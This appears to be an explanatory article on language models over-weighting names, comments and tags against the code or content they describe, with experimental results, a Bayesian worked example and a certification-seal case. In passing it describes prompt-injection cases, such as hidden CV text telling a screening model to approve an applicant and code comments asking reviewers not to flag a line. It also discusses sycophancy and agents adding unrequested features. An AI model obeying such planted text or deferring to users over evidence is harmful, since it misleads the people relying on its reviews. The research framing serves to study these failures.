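# Language models trusting names, labels and metadata over the actual contents

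## Labels, contents and how much a label should count

Language models now review code, choose among software tools and answer questions using documents found by search. Most of this material comes with text describing it, such as function names, file comments, tool descriptions, publishers' names and tags like "audited" or "verified". This text is usually accurate and saves work. When it is wrong, a model that relies on it can answer wrongly even though it has the means to answer correctly.

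Take a function of two lines:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    return sorted(items)
```

Suppose a function's name suggests that it removes duplicates from a list, but its code only sorts the list and keeps every repeat. A model that describes the function as removing duplicates has trusted the name over the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) show a case of this kind. When they put misleading names into an otherwise unchanged function, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old, wrote a summary that matched the names and contradicted the code.

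A language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The name, the comment above it, the code and the user's question all arrive in that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass data separately from the query so that the engine never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent built-in way to keep a name apart from the contents it labels. Developers can add markers and train a model to respect them, but the model has to learn the distinction and will sometimes get it wrong.

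*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models by giving them a text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user, such as one about a bad night's sleep. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 66.7% (OLMo-2-32B). Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three frontier models tested, did so in 19.0% of cases. Adding a blank line did not significantly help any of the models, but putting explicit markers around the pasted text reduced Opus's rate to 2.0%. Remarks that matched the surrounding text, such as a code comment below code, were included more often, 56.0% of the time for Opus, though they also differed in meaning, so style may not explain the whole increase. The test measured whether models can tell who wrote a line, which is only weak evidence about whether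 they would believe it. But labels usually appear right beside their content and in a matching style, and these were the conditions in which the models had the most trouble telling sources apart.

### Terms

A *label* is any text, such as a name, comment, description, source name or status tag, that describes what something is or how good it is without being the thing itself. The *content* is what the label describes, such as the code that runs, the tool's behaviour, or the document's claims and evidence. The names programmers give functions, parameters and variables are also called *identifiers*. Whether text counts as label or content can depend on the task. If a user wants the spelling in the comments corrected, the comments are the content.

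*Over-reliance* means giving a label more weight than its reliability warrants, so that it overrides content the model could have used. A model can therefore over-rely on a label that happens to be true, and it can follow a false one without over-relying if it had nothing better to go on. The term comes from research on people who work with automated aids. Liu and Gao (2026) recount in *Trusting the Tool* that this research also uses the term *disuse* for ignoring an aid that would have helped, and that it ties appropriate reliance to how reliable the aid actually is.

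To detect over-reliance on labels, researchers have to change the label while keeping the content fixed. A *conflict test* does this by making the label accurate, absent or false. Shen and colleagues show a model the same program with its original names, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and with names borrowed from an unrelated program. The program behaves identically in all three versions, so a change in the model's answers must come from the names.

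A variant keeps a false statement fixed and changes only the word in front of it. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and chose one wrong option for each. Before the question they placed a line asserting that this option was the answer. GPT-5.5, then a recent OpenAI model, answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the line. With it, the results depended heavily on the label:

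| Word in front of the false line | Share of questions on which GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer |
|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% |
| no label | 72.4% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% |

Part of this gap is defensible. A reference is more often right than a sample answer, and a model ought to follow many instructions. The 72.4% rate with no label is harder to defend, because the model could answer most of these questions unaided but still replaced its answer with one from an unsupported line. Adding "Reference:" raised that rate by about 8 percentage points, while "Example:" lowered it by 61. The ranking of labels also varied between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, adopted the planted answer most often under "Zorple:", a word the experimenters made up.

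On school arithmetic problems, where GPT-5.5 had to derive the answer rather than pick an option, it adopted a misleading earlier solution in 0.0% of cases. Labels seem to have the most influence when the model can repeat an assertion as its answer without working it out.

Much of the research on labels comes from code review. Reviewers often examine a *pull request*, a proposed code change with a title and a description, before it is merged into the main code. Two rates measure how well a reviewer, human or model, does this. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags. Both are needed, because a reviewer that flags every item has a perfect detection rate but can't tell faulty items from sound ones.

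### What else the model has to go on

How much weight a label deserves depends first on what other evidence is within reach.

Often the model can see the content, and the content settles the question. This is true of the two-line function, and of a comment that a length has been checked, when the check either appears a few lines above or does not. Such a comment contains a *checkable claim*, one that the model can confirm or refute from the material in front of it. Liu and Gao built their experiments on checkable claims, giving models C and C++ functions together with notes from an analysis program. Some notes contained the false claim that a missing safety check was present, which the model could refute by reading the function.

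In this position, the label should count only as evidence of what the programmer meant, not of what the code does. If a function named `remove_duplicates` doesn't remove any duplicates, it probably has a bug, and a good reviewer reports the mismatch.

In other cases the label refers to evidence somewhere else. An "audited" tag refers to an audit report, and a comment that the caller has already validated the input refers to code in another file. The code in view can make such a claim more or less likely but cannot prove or disprove it. A model that can open the report or the other file should check it. If it can't, it has to weigh the label against what it can read, and it should tell the user that the claim is unconfirmed.

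Sometimes the label is all the model has. A model choosing among tools generally sees their descriptions but not their code. Similarly, if a program calls `encrypt_file` from a library outside the excerpt, the name is the only clue to what the call does. Shen and colleagues left such external names unchanged in their standard tests, because the excerpt does not show how the outside function behaves and a model may use the name as evidence. If the name turns out to be false, the model has made a mistake, but it has not over-relied on the label, because it had no contents to check. The model can still be at fault for presenting a guess as a finding, and whoever let it take a risky action based only on a description can also be at fault.

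Whether a comment can be checked may depend on the code supplied with it. "Input already validated" can be checked if the validating code is in the file, and otherwise refers to outside evidence. An experimenter who cuts a function out of its project can therefore make a checkable claim uncheckable without meaning to, and then count a sensible inference as an error.

### A worked calculation

Where the content does not settle the matter, probability theory gives the right weight for a label. Suppose a model reviews files from a project in which one file in ten is vulnerable, so that the odds are 1 to 9. Some files carry an "audited" tag. Past records show the tag on 80% of safe files and on 20% of vulnerable ones. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the update:

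odds after the tag = odds before × P(tag | vulnerable) / P(tag | safe)

The ratio on the right is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, so the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability of 2.7%. Using the tag is clearly right here. A reviewer short of time should start with the untagged files, whose odds are 4:9 (31%).

Now the model reads a tagged file and finds a warning sign that is 18 times likelier in vulnerable files than in safe ones. The odds that the file is vulnerable rise from 1:36 to 18:36, a probability of 33%. In a project with no tags, the same sign would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. The table shows this with counts for 1,000 files, assuming that the sign occurs in 90% of vulnerable files and 5% of safe ones.

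| Files | Vulnerable | Safe | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With the tag | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| With the tag and the warning sign | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| With the warning sign, tag unknown | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| With the warning sign and no tag | 72 | 9 | 89% |

A model relies too much on the tag if it finds the sign and still treats the file as a 2.7% risk, and it ignores a useful audit if it goes straight to 67%. The estimate affects whether the reviewer should flag the file. At 33%, flagging is worthwhile if a missed vulnerability is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, whereas at 2.7% the miss must be more than 36 times as bad.

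The same arithmetic covers the case where visible content settles the question. If the model finds a flaw that is 10,000 times more likely to appear in vulnerable files than in safe ones, the probability that the file is vulnerable is 99.6% with the tag and 99.9% if the project has no tags, so the tag makes almost no difference.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tag and the warning sign are independent given whether the file is vulnerable. That assumption often fails in real audits. If the auditors examined this line and cleared it, the sign should count for less than a factor of 18. If somebody has edited the file since the audit, the tag should count for less than a factor of four.

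The tag is useful only because of the gap between 80% and 20%. If anyone can add it, the author of a vulnerable file can do so as easily as the author of a safe one. The ratio then becomes 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the tag should carry no weight.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the same condition for the seals that certification companies sell to websites. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against the results of SiteAdvisor's automated safety tests. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Of its 924 certified sites in the sample, 50 (5.4%) counted as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without its seal. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2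 times as likely to carry the seal as a trustworthy one, so a visitor should have trusted a site less for displaying it. A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites counted as untrustworthy, but with numbers that small, the advantage was not statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding after an early version of the study circulated, replying that 12% of applicants fail to earn the seal and that every certified site has to change something first. Neither claim rebuts the finding, since the applicants who failed may not have been the untrustworthy ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as heavy junk mail and bundled adware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges the mismatch but argues that users care about these outcomes.

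The seal also became less reliable over time. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006 were. (Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and used their current behaviour instead.) The 80% and 20% in the worked example could drift in the same way, because once people know that a reviewing model gives weight to a tag, those with something to hide have a reason to get one.

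### Errors that resemble over-reliance

In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants an instruction in material that a model will read, and the model carries it out. In one of David C's examples, a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening model to approve the application. A misleading label asserts something rather than giving an order, and the damage comes from how much weight the model gives that assertion.

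Defences against injected instructions can miss misleading content almost completely. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to detect retrieved passages whose instructions conflict with the user's request. On held-out test data, it detected 99.4% of these passages, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. Rai then ran it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of fluent false statements that contain no instructions, and it flagged only two. The same model had flagged 14.3% of them before training, so training it to detect conflicting instructions made it worse at detecting false statements. This is one small detector that Rai never trained on false facts, but a team with an injection filter still has no reason to assume that it covers misleading labels. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), a defence that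 generates tool descriptions from a tool's code, also distinguishes comments that carry commands from comments and names that only mislead. It deletes all comments before the model reads the code.

*Sycophancy* is deference to the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) says it is popularly defined as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift in the response towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding and proper correction. The last condition excludes a model that changes its answer on good evidence, much as "more weight than its reliability warrants" excludes justified trust in a label from over-reliance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes tests that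 vary the user's stance while keeping the task fixed. These are in effect conflict tests with the user's opinion in place of the label.

The difference is where the cue comes from, and sometimes it comes from both places. A user who writes "I've already checked this file, it's fine" both states a belief and labels the file. Moving that sentence into a comment at the top of the file would show how much of its effect depends on the user having said it.

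Liu and Gao summarise the usual meaning of *hallucination* as fluent statements that neither the input nor the facts support. If a model reports that the function in the opening example removes duplicates, the statement is false, but it has a source in the input, the function's name. A report that the function writes to a database would have no such source. Removing the name should prevent the first error but not affect the second.

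Models can also misread code because its structure is familiar. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overgeneralise from common programming patterns and overlook small but important bugs. Because these errors come from the code's content rather than its names, they should persist when an experimenter replaces every name with a placeholder.

Over-reliance, by contrast, is a fault in weighing evidence that the model may have read correctly. This distinction led Liu and Gao to their study. They first asked deepseek-chat, a general-purpose model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, to trace short Python programs step by step, and found no error in 337 claims about program structure. Then they had it audit 30 pairs of C/C++ functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair. It judged 10 pairs correctly on its own and 11 with notes from the analysis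 program. Its statements about individual lines were again almost always right, but in several cases it abandoned its own correct judgement in favour of a note. These were small pilot experiments on one model, and they do not rule out misreading in longer or stranger code.

### Text that both asserts and asks

Some text is part label and part injection. For example, a comment above a memory copy might contain both a claim that the data's length is valid and a request that reviewers not flag the line.

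*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected text in web pages, handles such mixtures by recording separately whether the text contains a working instruction and whether it adds or changes facts that bear on the user's task. A reviewer can likewise treat the comment's assertion and its request separately. If the length check belongs in the same function, the reviewer can verify the assertion and should look for the check. The reviewer should not obey the request merely because it is in the file, but the request may still be legitimate. Many programming teams use comments to silence their automated checkers, and a model whose operator has told it to honour such comments is following the operator when it does so.

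To find out which part affects a given model, an experimenter needs four copies of a vulnerable file: one with neither part, one with only the assertion, one with only the request, and one with both. A lower detection rate with the assertion alone points to over-reliance, and a lower rate with the request alone points to injection. If the rate drops only when both are present, neither term describes the failure well. The experimenter could also add a copy in which the length check really exists. If the model flags the line equally often with and without the check, it probably did not look at the code.

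## Names inside code

Researchers can test names in code more cleanly than other labels, because a programmer can usually change every name in a piece of code without changing what it does. Python uses a name such as `total` only to find the value stored under it, so replacing `total` with `var0` wherever it refers to that value doesn't change the program's result. Two programs that differ only in this way are *alpha-equivalent*. A tool can establish this from the syntax alone, as Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) note in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, although no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

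Renaming can sometimes change what a program does. The new name may clash with one already in use, or code in other files may call a function by its old name. Some programs also treat names as data. A Python program can build a function's name as a string and then look the function up, and the testing tool pytest decides which functions to run partly by whether their names begin with `test`. Shen and colleagues exclude such cases from their standard tests. They rename only what the excerpt itself defines, change every reference to match, and check that the program's parsed structure is otherwise identical.

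The function below, adapted from one of their examples, computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. It appears with accurate names, with placeholders and with misleading names.

```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
    return sum(abs(x - mean) for x in numbers) / len(numbers)

def func0(para0):
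    var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)
    return sum(abs(var1 - var0) for var1 in para0) / len(para0)

def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    return sum(abs(odd - even_count) for odd in num) / len(num)
```

All three return 1.0 for the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

Replacing accurate names with placeholders removes information, so a model has to work out from the arithmetic what the names would have made obvious. A lower score may show only that the task has become harder, which is the main objection to treating every drop after renaming as over-reliance, and a good one. Replacing the placeholders with misleading names removes no further information. If a model answers correctly with placeholders but wrongly with misleading names, the code gave it enough information to answer, and it followed the names instead.

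### Recognising what a function does

Shen and colleagues call their set-up Face/Off. It uses original names, placeholders, misleading names borrowed from an unrelated function and, in a mild condition, words of similar meaning. The study dates from September 2026, but its main models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) are no newer than 2024. It also includes some smaller models that Shen and colleagues trained for particular tasks.

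In one task, four models had to decide whether a short description matched a function. GPT-4o-mini was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 84.7% with similar words in their place, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with misleading names. The other three also did worst with misleading names. Most of the extra errors were rejections of correct descriptions, and some of those rejections may be reasonable. A model that has read the code correctly might still reject a description of mean absolute deviation for a function called `even_odd_count`, because the name and the description disagree.

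That explanation is less plausible for another version of the task, in which the model had to choose between the correct description and a description of the function that the misleading names came from.

| Model | Correct choices, original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
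| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For every model except GPT-3.5-turbo, removing the names made almost no difference, while misleading names lowered scores by 20 to 25 points. These models could identify the right description from the code but still chose the wrong one in more than a fifth of cases. This is the study's best evidence of over-reliance. Changes to the prompt and the training data reduced the effect in a related task but didn't eliminate it.

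The placeholder version still carried some meaning, because functions from outside the excerpt kept their names. When Shen and colleagues moved those names away from the lines that used them, accuracy on the matching task fell by another 2 to 4 points. But the misleading version contained the same outside names, so they can't explain the gap between the last two columns.

Misleading names also made code search much less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Text-embedding-3, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search tool can rank functions by how close they are to a query. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the right function, so first place earned 1 and second place earned a half. The average score, multiplied by 100, was 91.5 with original names, 72.2 with placeholders and 47.2 with misleading names.

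The results for code completion are harder to interpret, because a half-written function doesn't determine what the finished one should do, and its name is fair evidence of what the programmer wants. Given a function's first lines, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86.2% of problems correctly with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with misleading names. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the mean-absolute-deviation function correctly with its original name and with placeholders. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, which gives 0 for the list above. The visible line computes an average, which was a reason to doubt the name, but a person might also have concluded that this line was the mistake.

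For one-sentence summaries, Shen and colleagues compared the model's wording with the descriptions of both functions. Misleading names shifted the summaries only partly toward the other function's description. The summaries were closer to that description than to one picked at random, but closest to the correct one.

Function names had the largest effect. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name, the summaries' average score for overlap with a human-written description was 16.8 for function names, 18.5 for parameters and 19.0 for variables. Function names had the largest effect even though they appeared only about once per excerpt, while parameters and variables appeared two or three times. A function's name usually sums up the whole function, so a model can borrow more from it when writing a summary.

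Summaries also illustrate the objection about lost information, because they often have to state a purpose that is not clear from the code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a class (a bundle of related functions and data) that implements the game Minesweeper. The model described the game when it saw the original names, but when the names were obscured it described updates to a grid line by line without identifying their purpose.

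The researchers then used GPT-4o to grade summaries of all the classes in a benchmark, ClassEval. Removing meaningful names lowered GPT-4o's own score from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. Two 2025 models, Qwen3-Coder 480B and Llama 4 Maverick, lost 15 and 20 points. On solutions to programming-contest problems, where a typical variable name is about two characters long, no model lost more than 6 points and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Contest code has few informative names to remove, and it often uses standard algorithms that a model can recognise by their structure. Failing to guess "Minesweeper" from an unlabelled grid shows a limit of a model's skill rather than misplaced trust in names.

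At the other extreme, the nearby code answers the question outright. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type, such as whole number or list, was clear from the surrounding lines. They then renamed each variable and left the other names unchanged. GPT-4o-mini named the type correctly for 82.6% of variables with their original names, 79.5% with placeholders and 84.9% with names that suggested a different type. Accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, and none of the three models' changes from the original names was statistically significant.

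False names can matter a great deal even when the code determines the answer, as they did in the choice between two descriptions. They had a smaller effect on the type question, which is narrower and included only one false name among many true ones. Either difference could explain the smaller effect.

### Predicting what a program returns

If names help mainly by revealing a program's purpose, they should matter little when the question is what the program returns for a given input. That depends only on the operations. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 examples from ClassEval and 96 contest solutions, picking complicated code and telling the models to reason step by step. Besides placeholders and misleading names, they tried strings of nearly identical characters. These are the results for the contest solutions:

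| Model | Correct outputs, original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Le and colleagues argue that the drops reveal dependence on names where the models should be reasoning about the code. The order of the columns suggests something else. Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds, cost less than 6 points, and for two of the models they cost less than placeholders did. Look-alike strings did the most damage to every model. If the models had believed the names, they should have done worst with the false ones. It seems likelier that they lost track of which variable was which, as a person would. (On the ClassEval examples the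 order varied between models, but with 37 examples each one is worth almost 3 points.)

Part of the drop may also be lost recall, since a model may have seen a public benchmark's programs and outputs during training. To check this, Le and colleagues changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On the contest problems, Llama 4 Maverick did so 9 times with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 3 with misleading names. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Familiar names apparently help a model retrieve memorised answers.

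*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,279 questions and found that altering the code reduced their accuracy at predicting outputs by 23.2% on average, the largest headline figure in this area. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the fall was 13.8%.

These figures combine the effect of bad names with the effects of other changes. Half the weight in the average goes to a version of the code that combines renaming with convoluted conditions and useless extra code. The other half goes to false comments, printed messages and hints. Lam and colleagues found that, for models answering without written reasoning, just replacing names with placeholders lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function was already called `f`, and by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where functions have descriptive names.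 Some strong models lost much more on LiveCodeBench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling by 16.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 16.4.

DeepSeek V3 lost less than 1 point to placeholders in Le and colleagues' test, which also used LiveCodeBench. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different selections of problems and possibly different releases of the model. But the obvious difference is that only one test had the model trace the program before answering. Lam and colleagues' results for three models trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, fit this explanation. None of them lost as much as 2 points on the version that combined renaming, convoluted conditions and extra code, though they wrote 1.5 to 2.4 times as much reasoning.

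So reasoning removes most of the harm from missing names, at least in those models. False names still misled two small reasoning models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested models on 20 short functions that an earlier study had given to 50 computer science students.

| | Correct outputs, original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
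| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

Both models did about as well without meaningful names as with them, but their accuracy fell by roughly 10 points or more when the names were misleading. Over-reliance on names should produce this pattern, which the students barely showed. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. The set has only ten functions in each language, so a few awkward ones could account for much of this. The other five models in the comparison scored too low on the original code for their results to show much about over-reliance.

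### When the grading depends on names

The way a renaming test is marked can also cause a drop in scores. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 to turn English descriptions into specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system may behave. When random strings replaced the original names, the share of correct specifications fell from 28% to 18% for Opus and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5.

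The automatic checker, however, looked for each required property by its exact name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description left out at least one of those names. A model could guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK` but not `Octvcq`, so it could write a correct specification and still fail. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the same answers by behaviour, the drop shrank to about 3 points for Opus and zero for GPT-5.

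They also trained copies of two open models on different halves of the tasks, so they knew which tasks each copy had seen in that training. On the tasks a copy had not seen, renaming still lowered scores by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 1.3 for Gemma 4 31B. Strange names can evidently make a task harder even when the model has not recently been trained on the original.

Writing specifications is a different task from reading code, so these amounts don't carry over to the earlier experiments, but the same grading problem affects them. Shen and colleagues scored summaries by the words they shared with a human-written description, so a correct summary of `func0` can lose points for using different words.

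### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Comparing false names with unfamiliar ones avoids most of these difficulties, because the original names are gone in both cases. The idea of giving a familiar name a new meaning goes back at least to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' 2023 study, though they had no version with unfamiliar names. Python allows a program to exchange two of its built-in functions in one line:

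```python
len, print = print, len
```

The Python line `len, print = print, len` swaps two built-in functions, so that `print` measures length and `len` displays text. Miceli-Barone and colleagues put a swap of this kind above each of 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probability each model gave to a correct version of the function's body, which respected the swap, and a wrong version, which ignored it. Every model, including those in the GPT-3 family, preferred the wrong version every time. In some families, the larger models preferred it more strongly. When asked to pick the correct version, the chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models succeeded 10 to 18% of the time. The wrong version was always the function's original text, so the models may have preferred it partly because they had memorised it, as well as because they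 were used to the names' normal meanings.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of 11 later models. Each prompt in its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, contains a program in a small C-like language and formal rules defining what every symbol does. The model must give the final values of the variables, whose names are random strings. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators, so `+` subtracts and `-` adds. Another version replaces these symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data. The table gives results for short, human-written programs under one of the benchmark's two sets of rules.

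| Model | Correct, standard meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Familiar symbols, exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to reason | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

The rules define every symbol in both of the last two columns, so lost information can't explain those results. Llama-3.3-70B followed the rules more than half the time when the symbols had no prior meaning, but almost never when they already meant something else. Misunderstanding the notation doesn't explain the results either, since most of the models scored close to 100% on multiple-choice questions about individual rules, including the exchanged ones.

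By 2025, the familiar meanings of symbols rarely misled the best model on short programs. But on long machine-generated programs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when familiar symbols had exchanged meanings. It was right 26% of the time, compared with 49% for unfamiliar symbols and 69% for symbols with their standard meanings.

Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, did better still with ordinary names in readable code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that it overrode wrong names in every such test, for instance by following the plus and minus signs in a formula. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because these were exploratory single runs.

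The same model behaved differently when asked to reconstruct readable code from a deliberately scrambled file. It kept the false names it recovered from the file in all 13 standard runs, across two programs. Guzmán Lorenzo examined the comments in 17 runs on one of the programs, and in 15 of them the model described the operation correctly while still using the false names. Telling it to check the names made no difference, but asking for a fresh implementation removed most or all of the false names.

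Guzmán Lorenzo points out that keeping the names is defensible if the job is to recover the original source. The comments suggest that the model correctly identified what the code did. But the next person to read the reconstructed code will see a false name and may not read the comment beside it.

### Names that steer what agents write

In all these experiments the code, or a description of it, already existed, but names can also influence what a model adds to a project. One small experiment had coding agents (models that write and edit files on their own) build a document management system and then extend it twice. The experimenters varied only a prefix on the names of the four initial functions: `secure_`, `safe_`, `unsafe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_`, or a control. A fresh agent carried out each step with only the existing code for context. Three runs of each of the six conditions produced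 18 projects and 54 tasks.

The agents added password fields and hashed the passwords (converted them to a form that is hard to reverse) in all three `secure_` projects and in none of the other 15, though the task didn't mention logins. If the prefix had no effect and exactly three of the 18 projects got passwords, the chance that those three would be the `secure_` projects is 1 in 816. That is strong evidence for so few runs, provided the experimenters didn't single out passwords after looking through the results for differences. It is little help in estimating how often this would happen in other projects or with other models.

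Adding features because of a prefix is also not clearly over-reliance on names. No code contradicted the prefix, and a programmer who names a function `secure_create_user` may well want hashed passwords. The agents were guessing what the programmer wanted from the only hint available, though an agent ought to mention any unrequested feature it adds on a guess. `energetic_` is a weaker hint because it has no settled meaning in software, but agents still added workers that run background tasks to projects with that prefix.

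The agents also copied the prefixes. After seeing `secure_create_user`, an agent would name its own new function `secure_upload_document`, so the next agent found the prefix in more places and had more reason to treat it as a fact about the project. The prefixes mostly didn't spread to new parts of the system that had little to do with the old ones, except for `energetic_`, which did in two of the three projects.

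## Why models follow a label they could check

A model that repeats a false name may have misread the code, or it may have read the code correctly and followed the name anyway. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because training a model to trace programs better would help in the first case but might not in the second. Liu and Gao came to the second view of code audits after their pilot experiments. In general form, the argument runs:

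1. The model can work out the right answer from the content.
2. Changing only the label changes the model's answer.
3. So the fault lies in how the model weighs the evidence, not in how it reads the content.

Both premises have to hold for the same model and the same kind of task. Even then, the conclusion doesn't account for the possibility that the model could have worked out the answer but didn't, because the label already offered one.

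### Can the model work out the answer?

In Liu and Gao's first pilot experiment, deepseek-chat predicted the output of 135 short Python programs from two benchmarks, 50 from CRUXEval and 85 from REval. When it reasoned step by step, it was right on 98% of the CRUXEval programs and 100% of the REval programs. Its written reasoning contained 337 claims about program structure, all correct, and 920 claims about values in a particular run. About 1% of the claims about values were wrong, for instance because the model had miscounted the passes through a loop.

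But CRUXEval's functions are only 3 to 13 lines long, and accuracy fell to 88% and 89% when the model had to answer directly. Chen, Bucur and colleagues found in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) that longer runs are much harder. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions, and tested 2026 models that could not run any code. Each case had one input that produced a short run and one that produced a longer run. In one case, the program went through a loop 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the longer one. The table shows the share of completed answers that were correct.

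| Model and reasoning setting | Final output, short run | Final output, long run | Variables partway through a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| qwen3.8-27b, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

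A longer input can also change which branches a program takes and how long its answer is, so run length may not explain the whole fall. But the first premise clearly doesn't hold for long runs, or for models that answer without reasoning. It is more plausible for most labels, because checking a label rarely requires an exact simulation. For example, to verify a comment that the code checks a length before copying data, the model only has to find that check.

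Liu and Gao tested whether a model could detect the false claims that mislead it. They gave deepseek-chat the notes from their audits and asked it only to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false reassuring claims (that a missing safety check was present) and 79% of the false alarming ones. It wrongly refuted only 2% of the true statements that a check was in place.

The model did less well when it had to catch every false claim about a function. Across 57 pairs of functions, it refuted all the alarming claims in 48 cases but all the reassuring ones in only 36. It can refute an alarming claim by finding a check in the code, but to refute a reassuring one it has to establish that no such check exists. Some of the errors in the audits may therefore have occurred because the code wasn't read properly.

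### Does the label alone change the answer?

The strongest evidence comes from the test in which Shen and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of a function. Three of the four models almost never erred with placeholder names but often erred with misleading ones, so the test supports both premises.

Names don't matter in every task. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on predicting whether programs eventually stop, and reports that anonymising function and variable names did not affect performance.

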